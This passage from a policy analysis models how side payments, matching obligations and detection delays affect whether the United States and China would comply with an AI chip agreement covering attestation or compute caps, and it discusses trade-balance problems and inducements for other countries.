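b ≥ (T − R) ÷ δᵏ − (T − P)

With the earlier illustrative payoffs, if a violation is detected after seven periods, matching alone falls just short of sustaining compliance. An extra payment of 0.2 per period is enough to make up the difference, while an inducement without matching would need to be 4.2 per period. Because the matching obligations provide most of the incentive, compliance depends less on Congress continuing the payment.

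The payment also weakens the payer's own incentive to comply, because it makes the deal worth less to the payer. Suppose American cheating takes four periods to detect, since journalists and employees may expose it, and Chinese cheating takes eight. Without a payment, the United States does better by complying, but China does better by cheating. An American payment of about 0.65 to 0.95 per period makes complying the better choice for both. Below that range China would cheat, and above it the United States would. If Chinese cheating took nine periods to detect, no payment would make both countries comply.

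Which government offers the inducement could therefore depend on the feature. For attestation, the United States might offer one, because China would reveal more that outsiders do not already know. For a cap, China might have to offer one, because the United States would give up more of its lead. China could offer rare earths or access to its market. Either government could also offer something other than goods. Gan finds that if both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, the pause in his example remains workable for 25.5 months instead of 18.9, because compliance becomes more valuable to both.

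An exchange of unlike things is hard to keep in balance. By November 2026 China was on course to buy the soybeans it had promised for the year, but it had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Its rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. A side payment in a chip deal would need a due date and a quantity that both governments could count. Small regular payments would be safer than one large concession, for the same reason that an advance payment fails in the model.

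Other countries may also need inducements. Scher and colleagues propose the same limits for the United States and China, but would offer other countries security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that still refused could face sanctions. Without such pressure, Scher and colleagues expect that the next most advanced developer elsewhere would catch up while the United States and China paused, probably within a couple of years. South Korea and Japan might accept attestation because their companies need American chips, but a country that wanted its own advanced AI could ask for much more.

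A mixed deal could also fail in more ways than a simple one. If Congress stopped the payment while American chips were still reporting properly, Beijing might end its own reports and the deal would collapse. Negotiators could prevent this by tying the payment to specific extra duties. For example, China might provide the same chip counts as the United States under the matching terms, and allow extra visits to its factories in return for licences to rent computing abroad. If Washington cancelled the licences, China could stop the factory visits while both governments continued to count each other's chips.
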